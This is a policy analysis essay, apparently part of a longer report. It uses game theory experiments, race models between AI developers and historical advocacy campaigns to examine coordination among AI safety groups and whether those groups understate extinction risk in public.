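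A warning that arrives late may still help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds of a game like Milinski's. Nine out of ten groups raised $120 when they knew that was the threshold, but only three did when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Other groups started with that range and learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Seven of those ten raised $120, and they contributed far more in the second half than groups that got no warning. A vaguer warning, of $84 to $156, had little effect. Even after the precise warning, only two groups raised the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, though this required just $22 from each player.

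These results suggest that warning only about how severe the danger from AI is may encourage cooperation less than intended. An official who believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, but has no idea which step would go too far, can reasonably think that building the next model probably won't. Describing what a dangerous system would be able to do, and how close current systems are to that point, would make it harder to reason this way.

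The severity of the loss may still matter, however. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a worse loss lets a group tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold. If each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, cooperation could be stable even with a threshold anywhere from 100 to 200. Extinction is so much worse than a delay that the tolerable range for AI might be very wide, provided that people respond to the difference in scale. Neither of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments tested the effect of a worse loss, because the average loss was always €15.

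Their players also knew that the loss was worth avoiding, because even the mildest version cost €10, while a fair share of the chips cost about €6. Someone who suspects that AI poses no danger is closer to the position of Milinski's students with a 10 per cent risk, and first needs a reason to think the danger is real. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, similarly concluded from theory that treaties usually fail to prevent a catastrophe when avoiding it brings a smaller net benefit, even when everyone knows the threshold.

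Nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies, and an accurate picture of the risk has to include that uncertainty. Campaigners could make cooperation easier by naming a precise danger point, but inventing one would reduce risk clarity. Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators wanted science to set the climate threshold because nobody would have believed one set by politics. When science can't narrow the range of possible thresholds enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs directly, for instance by restricting trade with countries that stay out of an agreement.

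### What rivals know about each other

Information about a danger is different from information about competitors, which can make a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in a model published in 2016. Each team has some level of ability and can give up some speed for safety. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it has taken, the more likely a disaster is. If the teams are hostile enough, the risk rises as they learn more about their own and one another's abilities.

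Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, found that whether knowing rivals' abilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead is. Teams that learn they are nearly level cut corners on safety to get ahead, while teams that learn they are far apart compete less. In the 2016 model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, so the first effect is larger. When luck plays a larger part, the second effect is usually larger, and making abilities public lowers the risk. Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's carelessness matters. The more the losers' precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, partly because each team leaves safety to the others.

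In both models, the teams choose once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. While the leading firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. Otherwise, there is no risk. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

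The firms' profits grow faster when both race than when both keep pace with safety. If the risk is too low to outweigh that extra growth, they can't sustain a joint slowdown. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival also catches up. If the risk outweighs even that loss, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the risk is between these two levels, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and firms that start level would both prefer pacing.

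In one of the paper's examples, this middle region covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1, and the actual rate is 0.9. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. Slowing down alone therefore reduces its earnings by 1.5 per cent, which is enough to keep both firms racing even though neither wants the race.

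Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, so a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. At low risk, no amount of openness makes pacing possible. At intermediate risk, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough, and at high risk it can continue however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

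Openness therefore helps when it lets rivals catch a broken promise in time to respond, and does harm when they mainly learn from it that the race is close. For AI, it could do both. A public ranking of models shows who is ahead but not whether anyone is holding back, so it may do more harm than good. An inspector who reports only whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace would give rivals more useful information.

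### The developers' proposals to pace themselves

In September 2026, Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. A statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

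Developers' support for joint restraint is weaker evidence of a stag hunt than it may seem, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to call for restraint and then abandon it.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though its smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The safety benefit was tiny, but Anthropic gave up more by delaying than it would have by making a speech. However, rivals can't see a delay inside a company as easily as Brandts and Cooper's players could see a colleague's extra effort. The delay also didn't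 depend on what rivals did, unlike the conditional pause that some protesters demand. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level, so a leader's delay alone gives the lagging firm no reason to slow down.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a November 2026 report by The Next Web, they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

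Such limits would give developers a shared threshold where no natural one exists. But in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, a group that fell short of the threshold lost money automatically. A developer that passed an agreed limit would lose nothing unless the others noticed and responded, so much depends on how the limit is measured.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic criticised the suggested measure, perplexity. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. If Kaplan is right, a developer could keep racing while its score stayed the same, and its rivals would know no more than if it had hidden the model. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures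 on the measure and offered to work with OpenAI on it, which gives rivals at least a little more information.

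## What happened in earlier campaigns

Advocates for other causes have also had to choose between a joint effort and a safer course of their own, and several of their campaigns were won or lost long ago. Unlike the students in the experiments, these groups had to raise money while they worked together, and they often disagreed about their goals.

### When interest groups join forces

*Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (Hojnacki, 1997) combined a statistical analysis of such decisions with interviews. In Hojnacki's model, a group weighs how much an alliance would improve its chances against the need to keep a distinct identity. Groups tended to stay out if their interest in the issue was narrow or their potential allies seemed to have little to offer. Groups found joining more attractive when the alliance included an organisation they considered "pivotal" to success,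 when they faced strong organised opposition, or when they represented a cause more than a material interest. AI safety groups meet at least the last two conditions, so on this evidence they should be fairly willing to join alliances.

*Networking vs. Allying* (Mahoney 2007) reports that formal lobbying coalitions were much rarer in the European Union than in the United States, based on interviews with 149 lobbyists working on 47 randomly chosen issues. Mahoney tentatively attributes this to American policymakers being more directly accountable to voters. An elected politician has more reason to care that twenty groups signed a letter, because the signatures suggest how the public might react. A joint letter may therefore do less for AI groups when its readers are appointed officials.

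*Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviewed 80 articles on the subject. Sixteen of them tested a total of 77 hypotheses about why a group joins a coalition, and the evidence supported 57. The hypotheses about single factors fell into nine types.

| What is supposed to affect joining | Hypotheses supported |
|---|---|
| Third parties who can connect the groups | 3 of 3 |
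| The group's weakness | 11 of 12 |
| A prominent or hotly contested issue | 6 of 7 |
| Values or personalities that favour sharing | 6 of 7 |
| The group's strength | 5 of 7 |
| Features of the coalition, such as the number of possible partners | 5 of 7 |
| Political closeness between the groups | 7 of 11 |
| Competition and other outside pressures | 10 of 16 |
| Whether the group is an NGO or a business group, and how far it depends on its members for resources | 3 of 5 |

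The table counts how often researchers found what they predicted, not how large the effects were. It also supports both the idea that weak groups join and the idea that strong ones do. Pritoni and colleagues suggest that weak groups have the most to gain from pooling resources, but that a group below some minimum size can't join at all. The middling score for political closeness is encouraging for a divided movement, since groups that disagree about most things sometimes work together on one issue.

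It is much less clear that coalitions win. Pritoni and colleagues cite some studies in which groups that joined coalitions had more influence and others in which they had less. Part of the reason may be that groups form coalitions on the most contested issues, where anyone would struggle, so a poor record would not by itself show that coalitions are ineffective.

Members of a coalition can still leave the work to others. Hojnacki (1998), in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, argued that reputation can prevent this, because a group known for doing its share will find allies more easily next time. Reputation works only if the allies can easily see who did what. They can't easily see how a group behaves in a private meeting with an official, so reputation gives the group little reason to be blunt there.

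### Competing for money and a name

Groups join coalitions partly for access to money, information and political contacts, according to research summarised by the Public Welfare Foundation (2025). But they also compete for these, and donors need a reason to choose one group over another. Schwenger and colleagues surveyed more than 1,200 NGOs associated with the United Nations and advised smaller ones to concentrate on their specific skills and on fundraising.

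This competition can change what groups say. In the preface to Bush and Hadden's *Crowded Out* (2025), Sarah Bush recalls finding that competition pushed organisations promoting democracy abroad towards a more technical and less confrontational approach. Jennifer Hadden had studied climate groups around the 2009 Copenhagen summit, where a surge in their numbers brought strength but also problems of communication and coordination. Bush and Hadden's earlier study of American groups, *Density and Decline in the Founding of International NGOs* (2019), argued that a crowded field encourages competition and discourages people from founding new organisations. AI safety is a far smaller field, with about 45 organisations, but having only a few funders may still make it feel crowded.

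Groups can sometimes cooperate and keep separate identities. Will Hathaway and David Meyer studied the peace groups that lobbied Congress in the 1980s, when a broad coalition was asking the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear arsenals. The groups showed politicians a united front while telling their own supporters what set them apart, which Hathaway and Meyer called "cooperative differentiation".

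The freeze was a simple demand that appealed both to people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and to people who wanted modest arms control. That made the campaign easy to join. In May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. Later that month it voted to fund the new MX missile, and some members supported both measures. The coalition had coordinated successfully, but on a demand so broad that legislators could endorse it without changing anything. Defenders of the campaign can reply that its pressure helped lead Ronald Reagan to negotiate, an effect that a vote count wouldn't capture.

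### Relief contracts in Goma

*The NGO Scramble* (Cooley and Ron, 2002) gives the clearest account of money undermining a joint protest. In 1994, after the genocide in Rwanda, about 800,000 refugees were living in camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire. About 200 relief organisations competed for more than $1 billion in mostly short-term contracts. Armed Hutu groups, including people suspected of taking part in the genocide, recruited in the camps, sold some of the aid and launched raids into Rwanda. These groups eventually had more than 50,000 members.

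Cooley and Ron drew on thirty-five discussions with staff at a respected charity they call "Refugee Help". Many of its staff recognised that their aid was helping the militants. The charity could have threatened to stop distributing food unless Zaire or the international agencies drove the militants out, but it would have needed other charities to do the same and couldn't be sure that any would. Its work in Goma also covered 13 per cent of its headquarters costs. During a security crisis in one camp, another Western charity made it known that it would immediately take over Refugee Help's contract if Refugee Help paused at all. "No one would have paid any attention if we left," a staff member said. Refugee Help stayed, organised no protest, and never wrote an internal paper on the problem.

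The rival's offer suggests that this was closer to a prisoner's dilemma, though it looks like a stag hunt from Refugee Help's side. A charity that kept working while the others stopped would have picked up their contracts, so each charity would have had a reason to break a promise to stop. If a strike depends on every charity taking part, one such rival is enough to ruin it. More discussion between the charities would not have fixed that, but a guarantee from the UN refugee agency that no charity would lose a contract for protesting might have.

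Cooley and Ron admit that Refugee Help might have stayed even without competitors, because it was helping thousands of refugees. If so, the charities disagreed about how to weigh their duty to the refugees against their duty to the militants' future victims. The Belgian section of Médecins Sans Frontières, by contrast, stopped bidding for contracts in Goma, gave up the income, and replaced its relief work with a campaign against the militants' presence.

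Competition also weakened standards in wartime Bosnia, though there were no contracts to win. The International Committee of the Red Cross insisted on interviewing prisoners of war in private and registering each one, so that it would notice if somebody disappeared. UN troops and European monitors, eager to show they were useful, began inspecting prisons too. They had little training, usually didn't insist on private interviews, and registered nobody. Prison commanders preferred them, and could turn the Red Cross away by saying inspectors had already visited. An official who wants to be seen consulting AI safety groups could similarly choose the one that asks the least.

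These three cases rest on interviews, many of them anonymous, and Cooley and Ron don't regard them as a definitive test. AI safety groups are also harder to replace than a contractor handing out food, because a funder that drops a blunt group can't quickly hire another with the same views.

### The tobacco settlement

In June 1997, after weeks of private talks, American state attorneys general announced a deal with the tobacco companies. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and accept some regulation by the Food and Drug Administration. In return, Congress would protect them from class actions and from punitive damages for their past conduct.

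Every major health group wanted fewer people to smoke, but the deal with the tobacco companies divided them. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had taken part in the talks, and his organisation and the American Cancer Society were willing to build on the result. The American Lung Association and the researcher Stanton Glantz were among those who opposed any legal protection for the industry. Each side had something to gain by acting separately. Myers had a place in the negotiations, and his critics could tell their supporters that they had never bargained with the companies.

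The tobacco companies abandoned the process in April 1998, when a Senate bill would have cost them more and protected them less, and they ran a large advertising campaign against it. In June, the bill's supporters got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed to end debate. That November, the companies settled with 46 states for $206 billion without accepting FDA regulation, which Congress didn't authorize until 2009.

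In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), Michael Pertschuk, a veteran of the tobacco-control movement, treats this as a lost opportunity and puts much of the blame on the movement's own leaders. Distrust clearly played a part, because Myers couldn't tell his colleagues what he was discussing, and some who learned of the talks from the press decided he had sold them out.

But openness wouldn't have removed the disagreement. Glantz and his allies expected lawsuits to damage the industry more than a law limiting those lawsuits would, so they preferred no law to one with immunity. In stag hunt terms, they saw the 1997 deal as worse than hunting alone. The split may also have hardly mattered. The Senate had met the critics' main objection by removing the limits on liability before the bill failed, and the industry's campaign still succeeded. A united movement could perhaps have won three more votes, but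 its opponents had far more money.

### The climate bill of 2009–10

The campaign for an American cap-and-trade law, which would have limited total carbon emissions and let companies trade permits, started with an unusually broad alliance. In 2007, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups joined large companies in the US Climate Action Partnership. The members agreed on a detailed plan, and the House passed a bill much like it in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Senate leaders abandoned the effort in July 2010 without holding a vote.

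The companies' loyalty always depended on the chances of a law passing. Membership gave them a say in how a law would distribute permits, which was worth little without one. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left in February 2010, when the bill's prospects were already poor. Among environmentalists, Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had opposed the House bill as too weak. They wanted a different law, so they weren't waiting for reassurance from the groups that backed this one.

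The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the alliance had built the wrong kind of coalition. Its leaders bargained with executives and legislators in Washington while Republican voters and politicians were turning against climate policy. They had not organised public support to counter this, and many had followed advice to talk about green jobs and energy independence instead of global warming. Skocpol compared them with the campaigners for health-care reform, who built a network across the states and got a law through the same Congress.

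Critics thought this account put too little blame on others. Joseph Romm, who wrote widely on climate policy, put more of it on Barack Obama's reluctance to fight for the bill and on a Senate where forty-one members could block it. Other critics pointed to the recession. The comparison with health care is also imperfect, because several Democratic senators came from coal- or oil-producing states and had local reasons to vote against a climate law.

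If Skocpol is right, the climate groups failed because of their message rather than a lack of trust in one another. They coordinated on a mild message aimed at insiders, which left them with little public support when they needed it. AI safety groups could make the same mistake even if they coordinated perfectly. The case doesn't prove that a plainer message would have worked, since nobody ran a comparable campaign that used one.

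### Landmines and marriage

Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and by 1997 it had more than a thousand members. A group joined by endorsing a total ban, and could then campaign however it liked. Organisations that cleared mines or made artificial limbs kept their own work and donors, so they didn't have to give up much of their identity to join. They also didn't have to trust the other members very far, because a member that did nothing couldn't undo another's work.

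Governments had more to lose, because a country that gave up landmines while its enemies kept them might be worse off. Officials could have spent years waiting for each other in disarmament talks that required consensus. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a treaty outside those talks and sign it within fourteen months. In June 1997, 97 governments publicly endorsed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban, so each could see how many others were serious. In September, the negotiators refused an American request for exceptions, including one for Korea. That December, 122 governments signed. The treaty was to take effect only after forty governments had ratified it, and it came into force in March 1999.

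The landmine treaty process dealt with distrust by making commitments visible and setting a threshold well below universal membership. Sceptics can point out that most signatories were giving up a weapon they hardly needed. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. A landmine ban could still save many lives without them, but a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would achieve very little.

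The danger for American campaigners for same-sex marriage was that one couple might take a case to the Supreme Court too early and lose, setting a precedent that could hold everyone back for decades. In 2004, voters in thirteen states approved constitutional bans. The next year, leading gay-rights groups agreed on a plan known as "10-10-10-20". They aimed, within fifteen to twenty years, to have marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten, some lesser protection in ten, and at least a shift in public opinion in the other twenty. The movement would then be ready to seek a national ruling.

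The plan turned a single all-or-nothing hunt into many smaller ones. Success in one state was worth having even if another failed, and campaigners elsewhere could copy what had worked. Different organisations could lead in different states. A group of foundations also pooled money through the Civil Marriage Collaborative, which reduced the pressure on grantees to compete for credit.

In 2009, a new organisation broke with the plan and, against the advice of established groups, hired two celebrated lawyers, Theodore Olson and David Boies, to challenge California's ban on same-sex marriage in federal court. The organisation and its lawyers had little to gain from waiting, and couples in other states bore much of the risk. The case restored same-sex marriage in California in 2013, but the Supreme Court ruled on procedural grounds and did not decide whether same-sex couples had a right to marry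 nationwide. It recognised that right in 2015, by five votes to four.

Jo Becker's *Forcing the Spring* (2014) gave the California team a central place in the story, which angered campaigners who had worked on same-sex marriage for decades. Public opinion may also have been changing so fast that either strategy would have worked. Some gay activists thought marriage was the wrong goal to prioritise, but they could pursue other causes without stopping the marriage campaign, so the organisers never had to persuade them. It would be much harder to proceed without their agreement in a campaign that needed every group to deliver the same message.

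### Whether a blunt group helps or harms the rest

Olson and Boies could have damaged other people's cases by losing. A group that speaks bluntly about AI could affect other groups less directly, by changing how reasonable they look. Social scientists call the influence of a movement's radicals on the fortunes of its moderates the "radical flank effect". Herbert Haines, who was the first to study it systematically, notes in *Radical Flank Effects* that it can help or harm the moderates. He found that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations rose in the 1960s as other parts of the movement became more militant.

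It is hard to tell from history whether radicals affect support for moderates or the reverse, since radicals may turn to extreme methods because moderates are winning all the attention. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) therefore used two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description never changed. The experimenters varied the first group's tactics and its agenda separately. In the animal rights study, the first group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails, and it wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. The second study did the same for climate activism.

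When one group used radical tactics, average support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights study and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate study, which used a different scale. Both gains are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. People saw the moderates as less radical by comparison and identified with them more.

A radical agenda barely changed support for the moderates. The change was about 0.02 of a standard deviation in each study, too small to distinguish from zero. But the agenda greatly reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights study, that support fell from 4.46 to 2.53, or about 1.1 standard deviations, while radical tactics reduced it by only about half a standard deviation.

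Plain speech about AI risk is more like a radical agenda than a radical tactic such as throwing entrails. If these results carry over, a blunt group would lose a good deal of support, while more moderate groups would neither gain nor lose much. That fits the stag hunt, in which the only group to speak out bears the whole loss, and it gives the other groups little reason to silence the blunt one. The analogy is loose, though, because ending the use of fossil fuels within a year is a demand, whereas saying that many researchers fear extinction reports what they believe. The participants were also members of the public, and an official deciding whom to invite back may judge differently.

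Later studies disagree about how radical tactics affect support for a movement. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports that radicals increased support for moderates in a British experiment with 485 people, but not in an American one with 455, where they only reduced support for themselves. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment in which extreme protests did not help moderates and lowered support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. In two further experiments, which Anthropocene Magazine covered in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme tactics put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider movement.

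Simpson and colleagues warned that their method might favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the British public before and after disruptive protests by Just Stop Oil. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so it is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be.

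*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify attitudes to the moderate group Fridays for Future in 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. After a month with more coverage of the radical group Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than similar coverage of Fridays for Future itself would have predicted. Comments at left-leaning outlets did too, but comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Over longer periods, articles showed no effect, and the effect in comments at left-leaning outlets turned negative.

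How the moderates respond may matter too. *They're going too far* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, in which a radical flank increased support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. AI groups can do that when the issue is violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that PauseAI and Stop AI both did so after an alleged threat against OpenAI's offices. But if the blunt group has only said what the moderates privately believe, they can't distance themselves from it without giving the public a less accurate picture of the risk.

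## Do AI safety organisations understate the risk in public, and why

Several people in the AI safety movement accuse their colleagues of expecting a catastrophe in private and telling officials something much milder. If the accusers are right, the public isn't hearing part of what informed people believe. Those who hold back may be afraid of speaking alone, comfortable with their current situation, or wrong about what would happen if they spoke. Some may also be less worried than their accusers think.

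### The charge

In 2023, Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, described repeated conversations with people who thought that progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the work people do) should stop. These people thought a stop was infeasible, so in public they backed weaker measures and kept quiet about wanting one, to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying for personal gain. They also called it defecting, because everyone who keeps quiet makes it harder for others to speak up.

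They admitted that anyone who starts being honest will "suffer a personal hit in the short term", and expected the benefit to come when many people were honest together, which are roughly the payoffs of a stag hunt. One reader objected that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't disguise their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at these organisations held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

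Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls such understatement "cowardly". In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) asks people to name what they think the main problem is. They can do so politely, and tell a senator that he is free to disagree. He objects when people who fear that superintelligence will kill everyone talk only about terrorists making bioweapons. He recalls urging the guests at a dinner with an elected official to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

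Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded that it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had required even less. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He argued that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance evidently didn't think AI regulation was about extinction, since they described it as a handicap in the race with China or a favour to established companies. He also argued that proposing only reports made the danger harder to believe in, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more.

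Soares concedes that the veto fits both readings. The friend later became more optimistic about how much Washington was ready to hear, but pointed out that courage might not have worked in 2023 even if it worked in 2025.

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) made a similar demand of worried researchers who work for developers. They wrote that many of these researchers think the race is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or human disempowerment and would prefer a ban on AGI. Bagiński and Buteau want them to say so publicly, even if they add that they will keep competing until enough others cooperate.

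In 2026 the originator of ControlAI's campaign among legislators made the broadest accusation, that the movement has spent a decade finding respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. Someone worried about the risk can invest in Anthropic, join a developer's safety team, or work at a think tank that almost never raises extinction with policymakers. On this account, each choice is defensible, but together they meant the public heard about the danger ten years late.

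Three of these four accusations come from people connected with Conjecture or ControlAI, including Buteau, who has run ControlAI's Canadian campaign. The four are therefore weaker evidence than four independent reports would be.

### Measuring beliefs and silence

The best figures on what the movement's leaders believe come from a survey in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting. The organisers asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean was 34 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent.

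The respondents were at the summit because they worry about such risks, so their estimates are probably higher than those of AI experts in general. It is less clear whether they are typical of the movement. One commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of the field's thinking. Another listed five schools of thought as outside that group, including those around MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning, but an attendee replied that about half of these were decently represented. The question also covered risks other than AI and outcomes other than death. One respondent put the probability of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

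Leahy and Gabe had claimed that many people in the movement privately believed that the chance of everyone dying was above 10 per cent and that AGI development should stop. The survey gives some support to the first belief, if disempowerment counts as well as death, but it had no question about the second. The difference matters because risk clarity doesn't require anyone to favour a ban. The survey also didn't compare anyone's answers with their organisation's public statements, so it can't show that a particular group understates the risk.

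In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, CeSIA's head tried to measure what people say about the risk in public. CeSIA collected 1,534 submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and searched them for specific words. A reader thought the word search missed too much and had an AI model check every submission for concern about loss of control, however it was worded. CeSIA's head then used another model to review 64 submissions that CeSIA's tool had tagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals.

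| What the count covered | Submissions out of 1,534 |
|---|---|
| The word "cyber" | 518 |
| Biological risk | 32 |
| The word "superintelligence" | 15 |
| The phrase "artificial general intelligence" | 15 |
| The word "takeover" | 1 |
| Loss of control or something similar, in any wording (the reader's count) | 108 |
| Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence (the second count by CeSIA's head) | about 9 |

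The single use of "takeover" mostly reflects phrasing, since 7 per cent of the writers raised loss of control in some form. Explicit mentions of extinction are still very rare. The head of CeSIA, who openly declares an interest as the leader of an advocacy group, takes this as a sign of self-censorship. But the submissions came from all kinds of bodies, including governments, the African Union and an interfaith forum. Most of the writers probably had no private fear of extinction to censor, so the count is better evidence that few people think about the danger than that many hide it.

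Comparing what the same people say in private and in public would be more useful. CeSIA's head does this roughly, reporting that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely about existential risk in private obscure it in public. The joint submission from around ten groups that named no risks is a documented case. The broader claim relies on the experience of CeSIA's head alone, who names no think tanks.

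The estimate of 3.6 American researchers for every advocate also came from someone with a stake in the answer. The director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, used organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages to sort people by job title, and counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 advocates. At the time, the center was running out of money, and its director wanted the movement to shift people from research into advocacy. The count left out the center's own ten staff because they would probably soon be looking for other jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. The count also left out the research group Epoch AI, and adding its 22 staff to the researchers would raise the original ratio to about 4.

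Either way, researchers clearly outnumber advocates, but you can't tell from a job title how frank someone is. The director's reason for not publishing the list of names is better evidence. Some organisations that appear to focus on catastrophic risk try hard to look like ordinary think tanks with broad interests, and the director didn't want a fight about exposing them.

### What a group gains by being vague

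The most obvious gain is access. CeSIA's head says that officials invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that international institutions give pure advocacy groups only limited access. CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website after someone argued that this would make it look more institutional. Its head now considers that a mistake, though not an urgent one to fix, because the website is mainly meant to help CeSIA gain access. A reader warned that the omission might do the opposite, because an official who had just heard about extinction in a meeting could look up CeSIA, find nothing on the subject, and decide that it couldn't be very serious.

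Being vague about the risk may also help organisations raise money. The originator of ControlAI's campaign says that potential donors often asked why they shouldn't fund something less awkward. The Center for AI Policy's director says most of the movement's institutional donors turned the center down. Both were describing donors whose money they had wanted. CeSIA's head thought the center's strategy was sound, but doesn't know why the donors refused and accepts that they may have had good reasons. One possible reason, unrelated to respectability, is that clumsy advocacy can turn AI safety into a partisan issue, while a bad research project usually just wastes money.

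Employees of AI developers have careers to protect as well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee asked to stay anonymous for fear of professional retaliation.

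A Google DeepMind safety researcher described a milder version in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*. The researcher said that someone who kept saying on podcasts that the race should stop would probably lose permission to give interviews. The researcher tries to say only true things, avoids some subjects, and regrets that listeners who take an interview as a full account of the researcher's views may draw wrong conclusions, but thinks the influence gained inside the company is worth it.

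None of these people need be selfish. A group that keeps its access can use it to advance AI safety, and a researcher who stays at a developer may make its models safer. Their motives are hard to judge from outside because the choice that protects someone's career is often one they can also defend as best for everyone. They may not be sure themselves which reason led them to it.

### Views that seem rarer than they are

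Soares's dinner guests apparently thought the official would find talk of extinction strange. If most people at a table privately share a worry but each thinks the others would be shocked by it, the result is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone stays quiet and takes the others' silence as evidence that the worry is rare.

Pluralistic ignorance can keep people in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, but it is a separate problem. In the earlier example, eight of ten groups have to speak, and speaking makes sense only if the chance of success is above 75 per cent. Suppose each group thinks that any other group has a 40 per cent chance of sharing its view. Even if every group that shares the view would speak, the chance that at least seven of the other nine do so is about 2.5 per cent. If somebody then publishes a reliable survey in which 90 per cent of groups hold the view, the chance rises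 to 95 per cent and speaking makes sense, although nobody has made a promise or changed their mind about AI.

The survey works less well if people doubt that others will act on their beliefs. If only nine in ten of the groups that hold the view would voice it, the chance of success drops to 76 per cent, just enough to justify joining. If they doubt each other any more than that, they all stay quiet, even though they now know they agree.

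To find pluralistic ignorance, a researcher has to ask people what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. The summit survey included only the first question. Some anecdotes do suggest pluralistic ignorance. Leahy and Gabe say people often told them that most of the movement disagreed with them about stopping AGI, when many of its members had privately said they agreed. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, commenting on Bagiński and Buteau's post, described a herd mentality in which nearly everyone watches everyone else instead of acting on their own view of what is risky to say. This person had been vaguely afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when they were roughly indifferent about leaving, and in hindsight could often find nothing concrete to fear.

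*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a more recent possible case. The sources said that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that some think the companies should stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

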